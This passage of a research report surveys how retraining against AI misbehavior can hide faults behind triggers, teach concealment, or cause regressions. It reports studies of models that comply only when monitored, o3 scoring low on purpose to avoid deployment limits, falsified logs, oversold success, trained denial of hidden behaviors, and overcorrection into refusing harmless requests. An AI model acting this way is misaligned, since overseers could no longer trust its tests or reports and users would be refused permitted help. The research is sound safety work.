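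Averages over all users are misleading, however, when the trigger is concentrated among one group of them. If an outside company builds a product whose system prompt asks for every answer as a Python string, all of its users' prompts carry the trigger. With the mixed model, those users would get misaligned answers at roughly the 22 percent rate, even though the developer's overall figures looked fine.

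The experiments also use small, artificial datasets, and Dubiński and colleagues call their setting a toy one. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but in only two of 12 open models. It developed after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and stopping training early often prevented it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat in certain contexts without becoming broadly misaligned.

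These results give good reason to doubt that most released models contain a hidden version of the broad misbehavior seen in the laboratory. They give less reason to trust a clean test after a repair, because they address whether bad data makes a model broadly misaligned, not whether retraining hides the fault from the tests. Rao and colleagues' finding about answer length also makes it more plausible that a trivial feature could act as a trigger.

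*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) provides some evidence from commercial models too. It found that unintended behaviors appearing in the wrong context are widespread in leading models. Post-training data comes in separate batches, each with its own style and format, and a model can learn to link a behavior to the format of the batch that taught it. The behaviors in that study, such as needlessly contradicting the user, were much milder than emergent misalignment, but a serious fault could be tied to a prompt's format in the same way.

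### Tests that would find a trigger

If a developer knows which data caused the fault, it can ask each test question twice, once normally and once with features of that data added, such as the subject, the output format, the user's stated purpose or the system prompt. Dubiński and colleagues' maritime questions work this way, as does a test of models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. These models had seemed safe in an earlier study, but when researchers put the standard questions inside a similar classroom request, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3 percent.

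Each feature should appear in several forms. GPT-4o showed more misalignment when the question was presented as a template for a web application or as a form to fill in with code than when a note said the user was a Python programmer. If the developer used inoculation prompting, the test should include the inoculation prompt, rewordings of it and instructions that mean the opposite. The developer must also run the test on the original model, because some prompts might make any model answer badly. For Epifano's repaired model, the obvious test would add features of the bad medical data to the questions.

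A model's internal activity may help developers choose which prompts to try. Kwon and colleagues compared each inoculated model's internal state just before it answered a prompt with its average state on the inoculated training examples. They ranked the prompts by this similarity and by how often each one caused misaligned answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.77 for the larger one. Similarity in the prompts' wording and meaning gave only 0.67 and 0.51. A developer could therefore screen many candidate triggers with little compute and generate answers only for the highest-ranked ones. However, the result is a correlation in one family of models, and the method requires examples of the data that caused the misalignment.

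Finding a trigger is much harder when nobody knows what data caused the fault. SURF, the search tool introduced in *Chunky Post-Training*, starts from a written description of a failure and tries combinations of prompt attributes, concentrating on those that produce the failure most often. It needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it. However, it can only search for failures that someone has already described.

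Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that a model produces a bad behavior on each test prompt, then use the highest probabilities to forecast the worst that will occur among many more prompts. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. But the method extrapolates from the tested prompts, so if failures occur only behind a trigger that none of those prompts contains, the highest probabilities will give little or no sign of the failures.

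## When training against a symptom teaches concealment

A fault that appears only in response to a trigger can escape a developer's tests even if the model isn't trying to hide it. Some researchers worry about a worse case, in which corrective retraining teaches a model to keep misbehaving where nobody will notice. They call an AI system scheming if it behaves as its developers intend when it believes it is being trained or tested, and pursues its own goals when it believes it is not.

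The worry rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The model has an aim that produces the bad behavior.
2. Training penalizes only the behavior that the developer detects.
3. Hiding the behavior satisfies the training as well as giving up the aim does.

If all three hold, training can remove the symptom while the aim stays. The model is then no more trustworthy than before, and the developer has lost the evidence that it is misaligned.

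An aim here means a tendency to bring about some result by whatever means the situation offers, and it doesn't require feelings or consciousness. A habit is a response that a certain kind of prompt triggers regardless of the result. A model that declares every programming task finished, even when the user keeps asking it not to, has a habit, but a model that does this only when nobody will run the code may have an aim.

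A simple calculation illustrates the third premise. Suppose RL deducts c points whenever a grader catches a model misbehaving, and compare a model that always behaves with one that behaves only when it seems to be watched. If a share q of the graded tasks look unwatched, the second model loses q × c points per task on average. With a penalty of 1 point and 5 percent of tasks looking unwatched, it loses 0.05 points per task. If every graded task looks watched, q is zero and both models get the same reward, so RL doesn't favor the one that always behaves.

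A tie doesn't determine which of the two models training will produce. Concealment is the likely result only if it is also easier to reach from where the model starts.

### Objections to the premises

The first premise is false when the fault is only a habit. Goodfire found such a fault in OLMo 2 7B, which complied with harmful requests far more often when a harmless formatting instruction followed them. Nobody planted this behavior; it came from contaminated data in the preference-optimization stage. Standard safety tests miss it because they present harmful requests on their own. The model passes the tests and fails elsewhere, as a scheming model would, but its behavior can be explained without assuming it has an aim.

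One objection to the second premise is that training rarely changes only the answers it scores. If it did, models would be useless on new prompts. A developer can also grade tasks that look unmonitored, which raises q. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) doubt that adding such tasks would be enough. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants on the new tasks will score well on those too, so the guessing itself is never penalized.

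The objection to the third premise is that hiding misbehavior takes more skill than behaving well. The model has to tell watched tasks from unwatched ones, and it loses points if it misbehaves on a graded task by mistake. But a model that behaves well whenever it is unsure will rarely make that mistake, so the objection weakens as models get better at judging whether they are being watched.

### Experiments with planted aims

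In the best-known early experiment, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a chosen trigger. They then tried to remove the behavior with SFT, RL and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the misbehavior and trains the model on them. The behavior survived all three and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find. Because the researchers had taught the behavior by demonstration, the experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a concealed behavior, but not whether ordinary training would create one.

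Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) took up that question in *Training Natural Schemers*. They trained Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, on 11,298 synthetic documents and several hundred example tasks. The training gave the model the aim of helping as many people as possible over time, led it to value its own continued operation as a means to that aim, and encouraged it to treat rules as means to an end. Some examples also taught it how monitoring works, but the action they showed was always the same whether or not anyone was watching.

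They then ran RL in three settings where a company rule made the model less useful to the customer. In the sales setting, the rule was to push the paid plan, although the free plan always suited the customer better. A file showed whether a reviewer was monitoring the session, and under the rules, a violation found in review could halt the model's deployment. RL rewarded following the rule, and every graded session was monitored, so q was zero. The planted aim is kind and the rule is not, but the incentives match those in the argument.

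The table shows the difference between how often the model followed the rule when monitored and when unmonitored, averaged over four training runs.

| Company rule | Gap before RL | Gap after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the paid plan to everyone | 10 points | 95 points |
| Leave errors in free users' code unfixed | 1 point | 61 points |
| Pass sensitive questions to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |

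A gap of 95 points means that the model almost always pushed the paid plan when watched and almost never did otherwise. Before RL, the model already ignored the rule when unwatched. RL taught it to comply when watched and did not change its unwatched behavior.

A control model went through the same RL without the planted aims. In two of the three settings, its behavior did not come to depend on monitoring. In the third it did to some extent, but the model's reasoning was mostly about following policy. RL on monitored sessions therefore doesn't seem to be enough to teach concealment to a model that lacks a conflicting aim, so the argument depends heavily on its first premise.

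Mitrani Hadida and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They chose the traits to lead to this behavior, and the control had received far less fine-tuning. RL lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap peaked early and then shrank, so longer training might have produced a model that always complied. The result reproduced fully on one Qwen model, partly on a larger one, and not at all on Nvidia's Nemotron models. The concealment carried over among the three settings but not to an independent test, in which the model had to summarize a spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace it. In that test, the model misreported the recommendation 13 percent of the time before RL and 4.5 to 11 percent afterward.

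### Anti-scheming training on commercial models

The main attempt to train such behavior out of commercial models comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Schoen and colleagues studied covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks a rule or withholds something its user would want to know. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to consider written principles against covert actions before acting. Covert actions became much rarer in their tests but did not disappear.

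The rate of covert actions also changed when the researchers added or removed the models' reasoning about being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognizing the tests. Højmark and colleagues report that the training also generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training, as would be expected if a model learns what graders reward in certain situations and little else.

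*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), an OpenAI follow-up by two of the same researchers, traces where the awareness came from. They examined checkpoints of o3 from a stage of RL that taught it to solve problems, before any safety training. Over those checkpoints, the share of answers on alignment tests in which the model reasoned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this RL included no alignment tasks. They use "metagaming" for the broader habit of reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors that the task doesn't mention.

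The follow-up then compares the last of these checkpoints with the released o3. The differences reflect everything OpenAI did to the model in between. The anti-scheming training was a separate experiment and did not contribute to them.

| Test | Metagaming, checkpoint → released | Misaligned actions, checkpoint → released |
|---|---|---|
| Falsify a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
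| Score low on purpose to avoid being withheld from release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Claim to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't claim a near-complete repair, though the first row looks like one. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about graders, and they were still working on a way to tell which. Penalizing a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. In the second row, the released model did worse than the checkpoint on both measures, so OpenAI's training did not correct this fault, whatever it corrected elsewhere. The low scores persisted across many variations of the test, and the model's reasoning suggested that it was at least partly trying to avoid restrictions on its deployment or abilities.

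### Awareness of tests as a confound

A test of a correction understates misbehavior if the model behaves better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a corrected model recognizes a fraction *p* of the test prompts as tests and behaves perfectly on them. Its measured rate of misbehavior is then (1 − *p*) times its rate on prompts it doesn't recognize. If it recognizes 80 percent of the test prompts, a measured rate of 1 percent means a rate of 5 percent on prompts it doesn't recognize.

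How much evaluation awareness changes behavior seems to vary by model and test. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values skew their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost every model that received it, but the models might not have behaved the same way if they had worked this out for themselves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such awareness in the reasoning of open models had at most small effects on their answers, and work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the effects differed in both direction and size.

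A developer also can't rely on the model to mention that it has noticed a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. For each model, they looked for a direction in its internal activity that separates test prompts from real conversations. At the best layer, this direction ranked a random test prompt and a random real one in the right order more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to the test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did.

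The signal is modest and may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat. In the OLMo models, it was present before post-training and became stronger after SFT. A correction based on SFT may therefore start from a model that already distinguishes tests from conversations fairly well.

### The case for correcting the fault anyway

The opposing view starts from two faults that developers have found in practice, neither of which looks like the result of a plan by the model. The goblins came from a misjudged reward, and emergent misalignment, at least in the laboratory, can largely be corrected by briefly training the model on good examples.

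The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, calls such faults reward-instilled reflexes and contrasts them with flexible reward-pursuit. A reflex persists even when new evidence shows that it no longer serves a purpose. One example is the way Claude Opus models oversell their success. A model will readily acknowledge that a user dislikes this, but it is nearly impossible to get it to stop. If the model were trying to please the user, or even to fool a judge into thinking the user was pleased, it would change its behavior after the complaint.

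GPT-5.6 Sol is another example. METR, which evaluates AI models, detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it has tested on its standard agent setup. Yet the blogger, who uses Sol almost daily for software work, reports never clearly seeing it cheat. If Sol pursued reward everywhere, it would waste effort looking for answer keys that don't exist, and hardly anyone would find it useful.

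One person's experience is weak evidence about concealment, since users don't see a well-concealed fault. In the comments, an author of the metagaming study replied that models do cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding. The blogger accepted that this was plausible, and also that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but held that both depend on context. They still disagree about how much of ordinary use resembles a graded task closely enough to bring out the behavior.

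Other critics question the tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that if the behavior is only instruction-following, it is much less worrying than a model forming malign goals unprompted and should not be called scheming. This objection applies to the log test, where the instructions gave o3 a goal and strongly pushed it to pursue that goal, but less to the test for deliberately low scores, which set no goal.

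Incidents outside the laboratory are no easier to classify. A coding agent that deletes files it was not asked to touch may be pursuing another goal, or it may have misunderstood the request. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects such incidents and instructs its classifier to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. That avoids false alarms, but the resulting count can't show how rare real scheming is.

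Even if the concealment argument is right, developers have little reason to leave a known fault alone. Any hidden aim would have existed before the retraining, so declining to retrain leaves users with both the aim and the fault. If OpenAI had left GPT-5's replies to people in distress unchanged for fear of teaching the model to hide something, those people would have kept receiving harmful answers. Retraining can remove the warning sign of a hidden aim, but a developer can preserve much of that evidence by first saving the faulty checkpoint and its failing answers.

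### Telling a habit from a concealed aim

When someone changes what a model believes about the consequences of an action but keeps the task the same, the model should keep acting the same way if the behavior is a habit, but act differently if it serves an aim.

Højmark and colleagues built a test on this principle. They made two copies of an o3 checkpoint from late in its problem-solving RL, before any safety training. They trained one on invented documents saying that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The copy whose documents said the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other copy.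 For a checkpoint from early in the RL, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

The late checkpoint's honesty thus depended heavily on what it expected a grader to reward, which is hard to explain as a habit. It was important to put the beliefs into training data rather than the prompt, because models sometimes recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models, each trained to please a different target: the grader, the users or the company's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, though the user-pleasing model still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. The o3 evidence comes from a single RL run, and the unfinished checkpoints don't show how the released model behaves.

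A difference between watched and unwatched behavior is not enough by itself to show concealment. Before RL, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' control model followed the sales rule 47 percent of the time when monitored and 12 percent when not, a wider gap than that of the model with the planted aims. The control model's reasoning was mostly about following policy. A habit triggered by one cue can also produce a similar gap, so the information about monitoring should appear in several forms. After RL, the researchers renamed the fields in the monitoring file, moved it, rewrote it as plain notes and finally put the information in the system prompt. The model with the planted aims still behaved differently when monitored, whereas a habit tied to one cue would probably have faded.

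Another check is to reverse the incentive. In the test of deliberately low scores, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told o3 in one version that a high score would block its release, and in another that a low score would. o3's mentions of being evaluated increased over RL only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly.

A developer would run these comparisons on the model before and after retraining. If the bad behavior fell about equally whether or not the model seemed to be watched, the training reduced the fault itself. If it fell only when the model seemed to be watched, however that cue was worded, and returned when the consequences changed, a concealed aim is the better explanation.

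Asking a model whether it misbehaves is a poor test. *AuditBench* (2026) trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, and then trained them not to confess. The models admitted the behaviors less often on prompts that were not used in training, so a denial may show only that training has discouraged confessions.

A negative result on the belief test is not conclusive either. When behavior stays the same, the model may have no such aim, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. They also expect that more capable models could notice the implanted beliefs and suppress the behavior that would reveal their aims.

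## Regressions: what else changes when one behavior is trained away

Even when retraining removes a fault rather than hiding it, it can leave users with a worse model by damaging things that used to work. This damage is called a regression, a term from software engineering, where a patch for one bug can introduce another.

A loss is a deliberate trade-off, not a regression, if the developer expects it, measures it and accepts it in exchange for the repair. A company that stops its chatbot from estimating drug doses, for example, knows that some nurses will get less help. A change of style is not a regression either, because it alters how answers read without making them less correct or useful, even if some users dislike it. The shorter answers of GPT-6 Luna's October 29 version were an intended change of style, but its extra factual errors were a regression unless OpenAI had decided beforehand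 to accept them.

A change in style can cause failures, depending on how people use the answers. For example, a person reading code can ignore a friendly sentence added before or after it, but the sentence breaks a program that tries to run the whole answer.

### Why training on one behavior moves others

All of a model's behaviors come from the same weights. Suppose a developer trains against a fault. Let A be the loss that measures the fault and B the loss on some unrelated task. Each loss has a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves the weights against the gradient of A. If η sets the size of the step, the loss on B changes by about

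ΔB ≈ −η (a · b),

where a and b are the gradients of A and B, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results.

Suppose a toy model has two weights and a learning rate of η = 0.01. The gradient of the corrective loss A is a = (3, 1), and the gradient of an unrelated task's loss B is b = (1, −4). Since a · b = 3 − 4 = −1, a step that lowers A by 0.10 raises B by 0.01. If the developer adds examples of the unrelated task, each step follows the sum of the two gradients, (4, −3), and lowers A by 0.09 and B by 0.16. This is why developers mix ordinary examples into corrective data. But those examples protect only the behaviors they exercise, and developers can't include examples of every behavior a model has.

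### Overcorrection

Overcorrection happens when training suppresses acceptable behavior that resembles the fault. The usual example is a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests and also refuses harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that increased refusals of harmless questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that the released GPT-4 was less willing to answer opinion-survey questions in June 2023 than in March, though outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI intended the change.

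Training against sycophancy can overcorrect in a similar way. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their answers in two situations. In one, the model has answered correctly and the user objects without giving a reason. In the other, the model has answered wrongly and the user supplies a reference note containing the evidence. A good model keeps its answer in the first case and changes it in the second.

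Researchers used preference optimization to train Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure, but the model mostly learned to keep its initial answers, right or wrong. On a fact-checking dataset, it abandoned correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often after training, and it also corrected wrong answers 53.7 points less often when shown the evidence. Before training, it had corrected 79.9 percent of wrong answers on another part of the same dataset.

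The loss is sometimes avoidable. On questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training made the model give in 41.9 points less often and accept evidence 9.6 points more often. Training on both kinds of conversation also removed the damage on the fact-checking dataset, where the model still gave in 26.4 points less often than before. But this joint training failed to improve both behaviors on one of four datasets for Llama-3.1-8B and on three of four for Qwen3-8B, which had rarely given in to begin with.

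Ma and colleagues also found that, within each model, many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both behaviors. Adjusting the model's internal activity to reduce one behavior therefore tends to reduce the other. Removing the shared part of the adjustment improved the results only modestly, and not in every model.

### Another alignment failure made worse

A correction can also strengthen a different fault. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies methods that train a model to respond alike when a prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. One of them, activation consistency training, pairs a plain prompt with a version containing a cue that invites the unwanted behavior, then trains the model's internal activity on the cued prompt to resemble its activity on the plain one. Chen and colleagues' agents used a similar method against sycophancy,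 but it matches the model's answers rather than its internal activity.

Across 20 runs on small models that the researchers had taught to cheat, this method reduced cheating by an average of 55.2 points. In models they had taught to agree with users' wrong arithmetic, it increased the agreement by 18.8 points. Because these were separate models, the results don't show one fault replacing another in a single model. A test of harmful requests comes closer to showing that. On a scale where 0 means no harmful help, the models' average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, which is still low, but the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

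Many kinds of further training can weaken refusals, so consistency training may not be the only cause. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites work in which fine-tuning on entirely benign data weakened a model's safety training.

Consistency training probably made sycophancy worse because it taught the models to copy their answers to the plain prompts, which were already too agreeable. In Llama models that had only been through pretraining before the researchers planted the fault, it raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average. In the versions that had been through post-training, it made almost no difference. This effect is therefore less of a risk for a developer repairing a finished chatbot, who should still check first that the model behaves well on the plain prompts.

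Chen and colleagues cite this study as a reason for correcting ten failures together in the Opus 4.8 experiment.

### Lost abilities that a check let through

Their main experiments corrected one failure at a time, and a check on general ability was supposed to rule out methods that did too much damage. The check used 300 academic questions from MMLU, 200 school math problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. Each IFEval prompt contains instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and an answer counts only if it follows all of them.

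Chen and colleagues chose ten methods, one per failure. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of them, and GSM8K scores did so for seven. The fix for reward hacking lowered the GSM8K score by 10.0 points, and the fix for social bias lowered it by 5.0. All ten methods passed the check, but all ten lowered the IFEval score. The fixes for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations and hallucination lowered it by 9.5 to 12.0 points.

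These drops passed the check because a model fails only when its whole confidence interval lies below the original model's. With 200 items and a starting score of 80 percent, each score is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, so a model fails only if its score drops by about 11 points or more. A model that starts closer to 50 percent can lose more and still pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged.

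A drop can be statistically significant even when the two scores' intervals overlap. The errors in two independent scores partly cancel, so the margin on their difference is √2 × 5.5, or about 7.8 points. A 9.5-point drop from 80 percent exceeds that margin, so it would be statistically significant.

Instruction-following scores fell after all ten fixes, which is further evidence that the fixes affected them. If the fixes had no effect, scores would rise about as often as they fell, and the probability of ten falls would be 1 in 1,024. The ten fixes shared only five starting models, so they are not ten independent trials, but even five falls in five trials would happen by chance only once in 32.

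The agents' search may have pushed the losses close to the limit. The agents were looking for the highest safety score among the methods that passed the check, so a loss too small to fail it did not count against a method. The lenient rule does reduce false alarms. With about 150 methods and three benchmarks per failure, the ordinary test would wrongly flag about 11 of 450 comparisons even if no method did any harm. A developer could keep the lenient check during the search and then test the few finalists on many more items.

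To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point drop from 80 percent, an ordinary test needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03² ≈ 2,800

items per model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 provides the 80 percent chance of detection. The earlier estimate of 3,600 assumed a lower starting score and Chen and colleagues' stricter rule. Either number is more than twice the size of GSM8K's full test set, which has 1,319 problems. PEARL's apparently harmless repair of GPT-OSS-20B also rests on a test of only 200 questions.

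Rewording questions to make a test longer adds less statistical power than the extra length suggests. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about a model's self-interest, each in six wordings, but treats them as 30 independent items rather than 180 because answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree. Comparing two models question by question helps much more. Kaplan cites an analysis by Wang (2025) in which this was several times more powerful than comparing averages, though the gain depends on how many individual answers changed.

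### Negative flips

A model's accuracy can stay the same after an update even when many of its answers change. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 test items correctly, and an update breaks 80 of those (negative flips) and fixes 80 others (positive flips). Accuracy is still 80 percent, but the model is worse for people who relied on the 80 broken answers.

Researchers report negative flips in three ways, which give different numbers for the same update:

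- Yan and colleagues, who studied image recognition in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), divide them by all test items. The rate here is 80 out of 1,000, or 8 percent.
- Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide them by the items that the old model got right, which gives 80 out of 800, or 10 percent.
- *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides them by the new model's errors. That gives 80 out of 200, so staying with the old model would have avoided 40 percent of the new one's mistakes.

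A paired comparison, in which both models answer the same questions, also needs fewer questions when an update flips fewer answers. If an update breaks 9.5 percent of answers and repairs 6.5 percent, accuracy drops by 3 points. Detecting that drop takes about 1,400 questions with a paired comparison, half as many as with a comparison of averages.

Sheng and Lu measured flips in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as the one from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 points. Yet on MBPP, a set of programming problems, the old models had solved 121 to 296 of the problems examined, and the updated models failed 17 to 40 of those. In one math problem, a teacher has five classes on each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class who pay $15 apiece. Qwen2.5 got the correct weekly total, $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, the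 total if the weekday classes are counted only once.

A correction usually changes a model less than these whole new releases did, but it also brings fewer improvements to offset the answers it breaks. Echterhoff and colleagues, in *MUSCLE* (2024), found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one, and in some updates the negative flip rate exceeded 60 percent.

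Some flips come from chance. Xie and colleagues, in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), found them in text classifiers after even the slightest changes to the training process. A chatbot that picks its words at random can also answer the same question in two different ways. Kaplan therefore begins with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. Any gap between them is noise, and the developer has to allow for it before attributing a difference to an update.

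### Ways to limit flips

Xie and colleagues defined the goal as making the new model as accurate as possible while keeping its negative flip rate at zero or below some small constant. Training can't easily enforce such a limit directly, so they instead penalized the new model for departing from the old model's predictions. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. They also found that ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, reduce flips, but running several large language models for every answer would be expensive.

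In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) trained the new model normally and then moved its weights partway back toward the old ones. If α is the share of the change to keep, each weight becomes (1 − α) × old + α × new. With α = 0.7, a weight that training had moved from 0.20 to 0.30 ends up at 0.27. In their experiments with classifiers, this reduced negative flips without losing the new model's accuracy gains, and it required no extra computation when the model ran. After a correction, however, moving back toward the old weights also moves the model back toward the fault, so a developer would have to measure how much of the fault returns at each value of α.

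*MUSCLE* leaves the new model's main weights unchanged and trains a small adapter for each task to agree with the old model where that helps. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut the negative flip rate from about 10.3 to 6.1 percent. In an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, where accuracy had improved more, the rate rose slightly. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method for image classifiers that protects performance on the categories the model already knew, but the model may learn the new ones less well.

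Another approach keeps the old model running. Sheng and Lu estimated which answers were most likely to be negative flips and sent the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old version. They based the estimates on signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer, or how much less probable that answer was under the old model. The best signal varied with the task and the update. On math problems after the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, using the new model's confidence caught 40 percent of the negative flips. Sending requests back also loses answers that the new model would have gotten right, so only one of the three cases they single out, a Gemma update on programming problems, had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. When an update corrects misaligned behavior, the old model still has the fault, so this approach suits only requests that can't trigger it.

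One method that comes closer to a developer's problem after a correction is to train the model to match a frozen copy of itself. According to a note shared by Chen and colleagues' agents, this preserves general abilities far better than SFT on answers from other sources. The note also describes training on a larger share of ordinary prompts as an easy way for a model of about 2 billion parameters to regain lost ability.

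*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) proposes ReFrain, a method meant to let a model decline unanswerable questions without giving up any it already answers correctly. ReFrain keeps a single answering model and adds only the option to abstain. The researchers set the threshold for abstaining by measuring how many correct answers would be lost on held-out images. The same procedure could limit overcorrection into refusal, but it only controls whether an answer is used and can't improve a bad one.

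### Drift between released versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou made the best-known early measurement of how a commercial model changes between versions. They gave 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and asked them to work out step by step whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The June GPT-4 no longer worked through the steps. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four, and it said that almost every number was not prime.

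The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "composite" would get every question wrong. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so they concluded that both were guessing.

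In the later version of the study, which tests primes and composites in equal numbers, the March model still scores higher. This may disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because the two tests differ in difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while more than half of randomly chosen composites are even and so easy to recognize. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also found that without the request for step-by-step reasoning, the March model scored only 59.6 percent and the June model 51.0. Most of the drop therefore came from the June model no longer following that request, which is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

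The same dispute arose over programming. The study counted code as correct only if it ran exactly as GPT-4 had written it, and the June version had begun to add text around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such a change can break a product built on the model and affect users much as a lost ability would. By the definition used here, it is a regression for those users. A better prompt may bring back a behavior but can't restore a lost ability, so the difference matters for the repair. Zou himself, in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, says it is very difficult to tell in general whether these models are getting better or worse.

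Newer studies also report changes that an average can hide. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in a model even though the researchers had requested a fixed version. One component of the model's bias had halved while a related one had stayed exactly the same, so a single summary score could have missed the change. The model had also changed how often it reasoned before answering, which suggests a new policy rather than a loss of ability.

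Reasoning can also hide a change in behavior. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Operators sometimes turn reasoning off to save money, so a developer who tests only the default setting could miss a regression that affects some customers.

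Companies that build on a model can run their own tests before adopting an update, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes, but only if the provider lets them stay on the old version in the meantime. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer their own models to outside programmers. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, but only five document a name that customers can use to stay on one fixed version. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name deepseek-chat several times since May 2024. None of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one described in its safety evaluations. Six also restrict benchmarking or competitive use in their terms of service, which may discourage outside testing.

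## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users too heavily. Companies seldom explain why a new version of a model behaves worse than the old one, but OpenAI published two explanations.

The April 2025 update was routine and was not meant to correct misaligned behavior. By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two accounts, OpenAI says it wanted to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective. The update made GPT-4o flatter users as a side effect, and OpenAI stopped this without retraining the model. OpenAI published its account of training a model against sycophancy in August, with GPT-5.

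### From rollout to rollback

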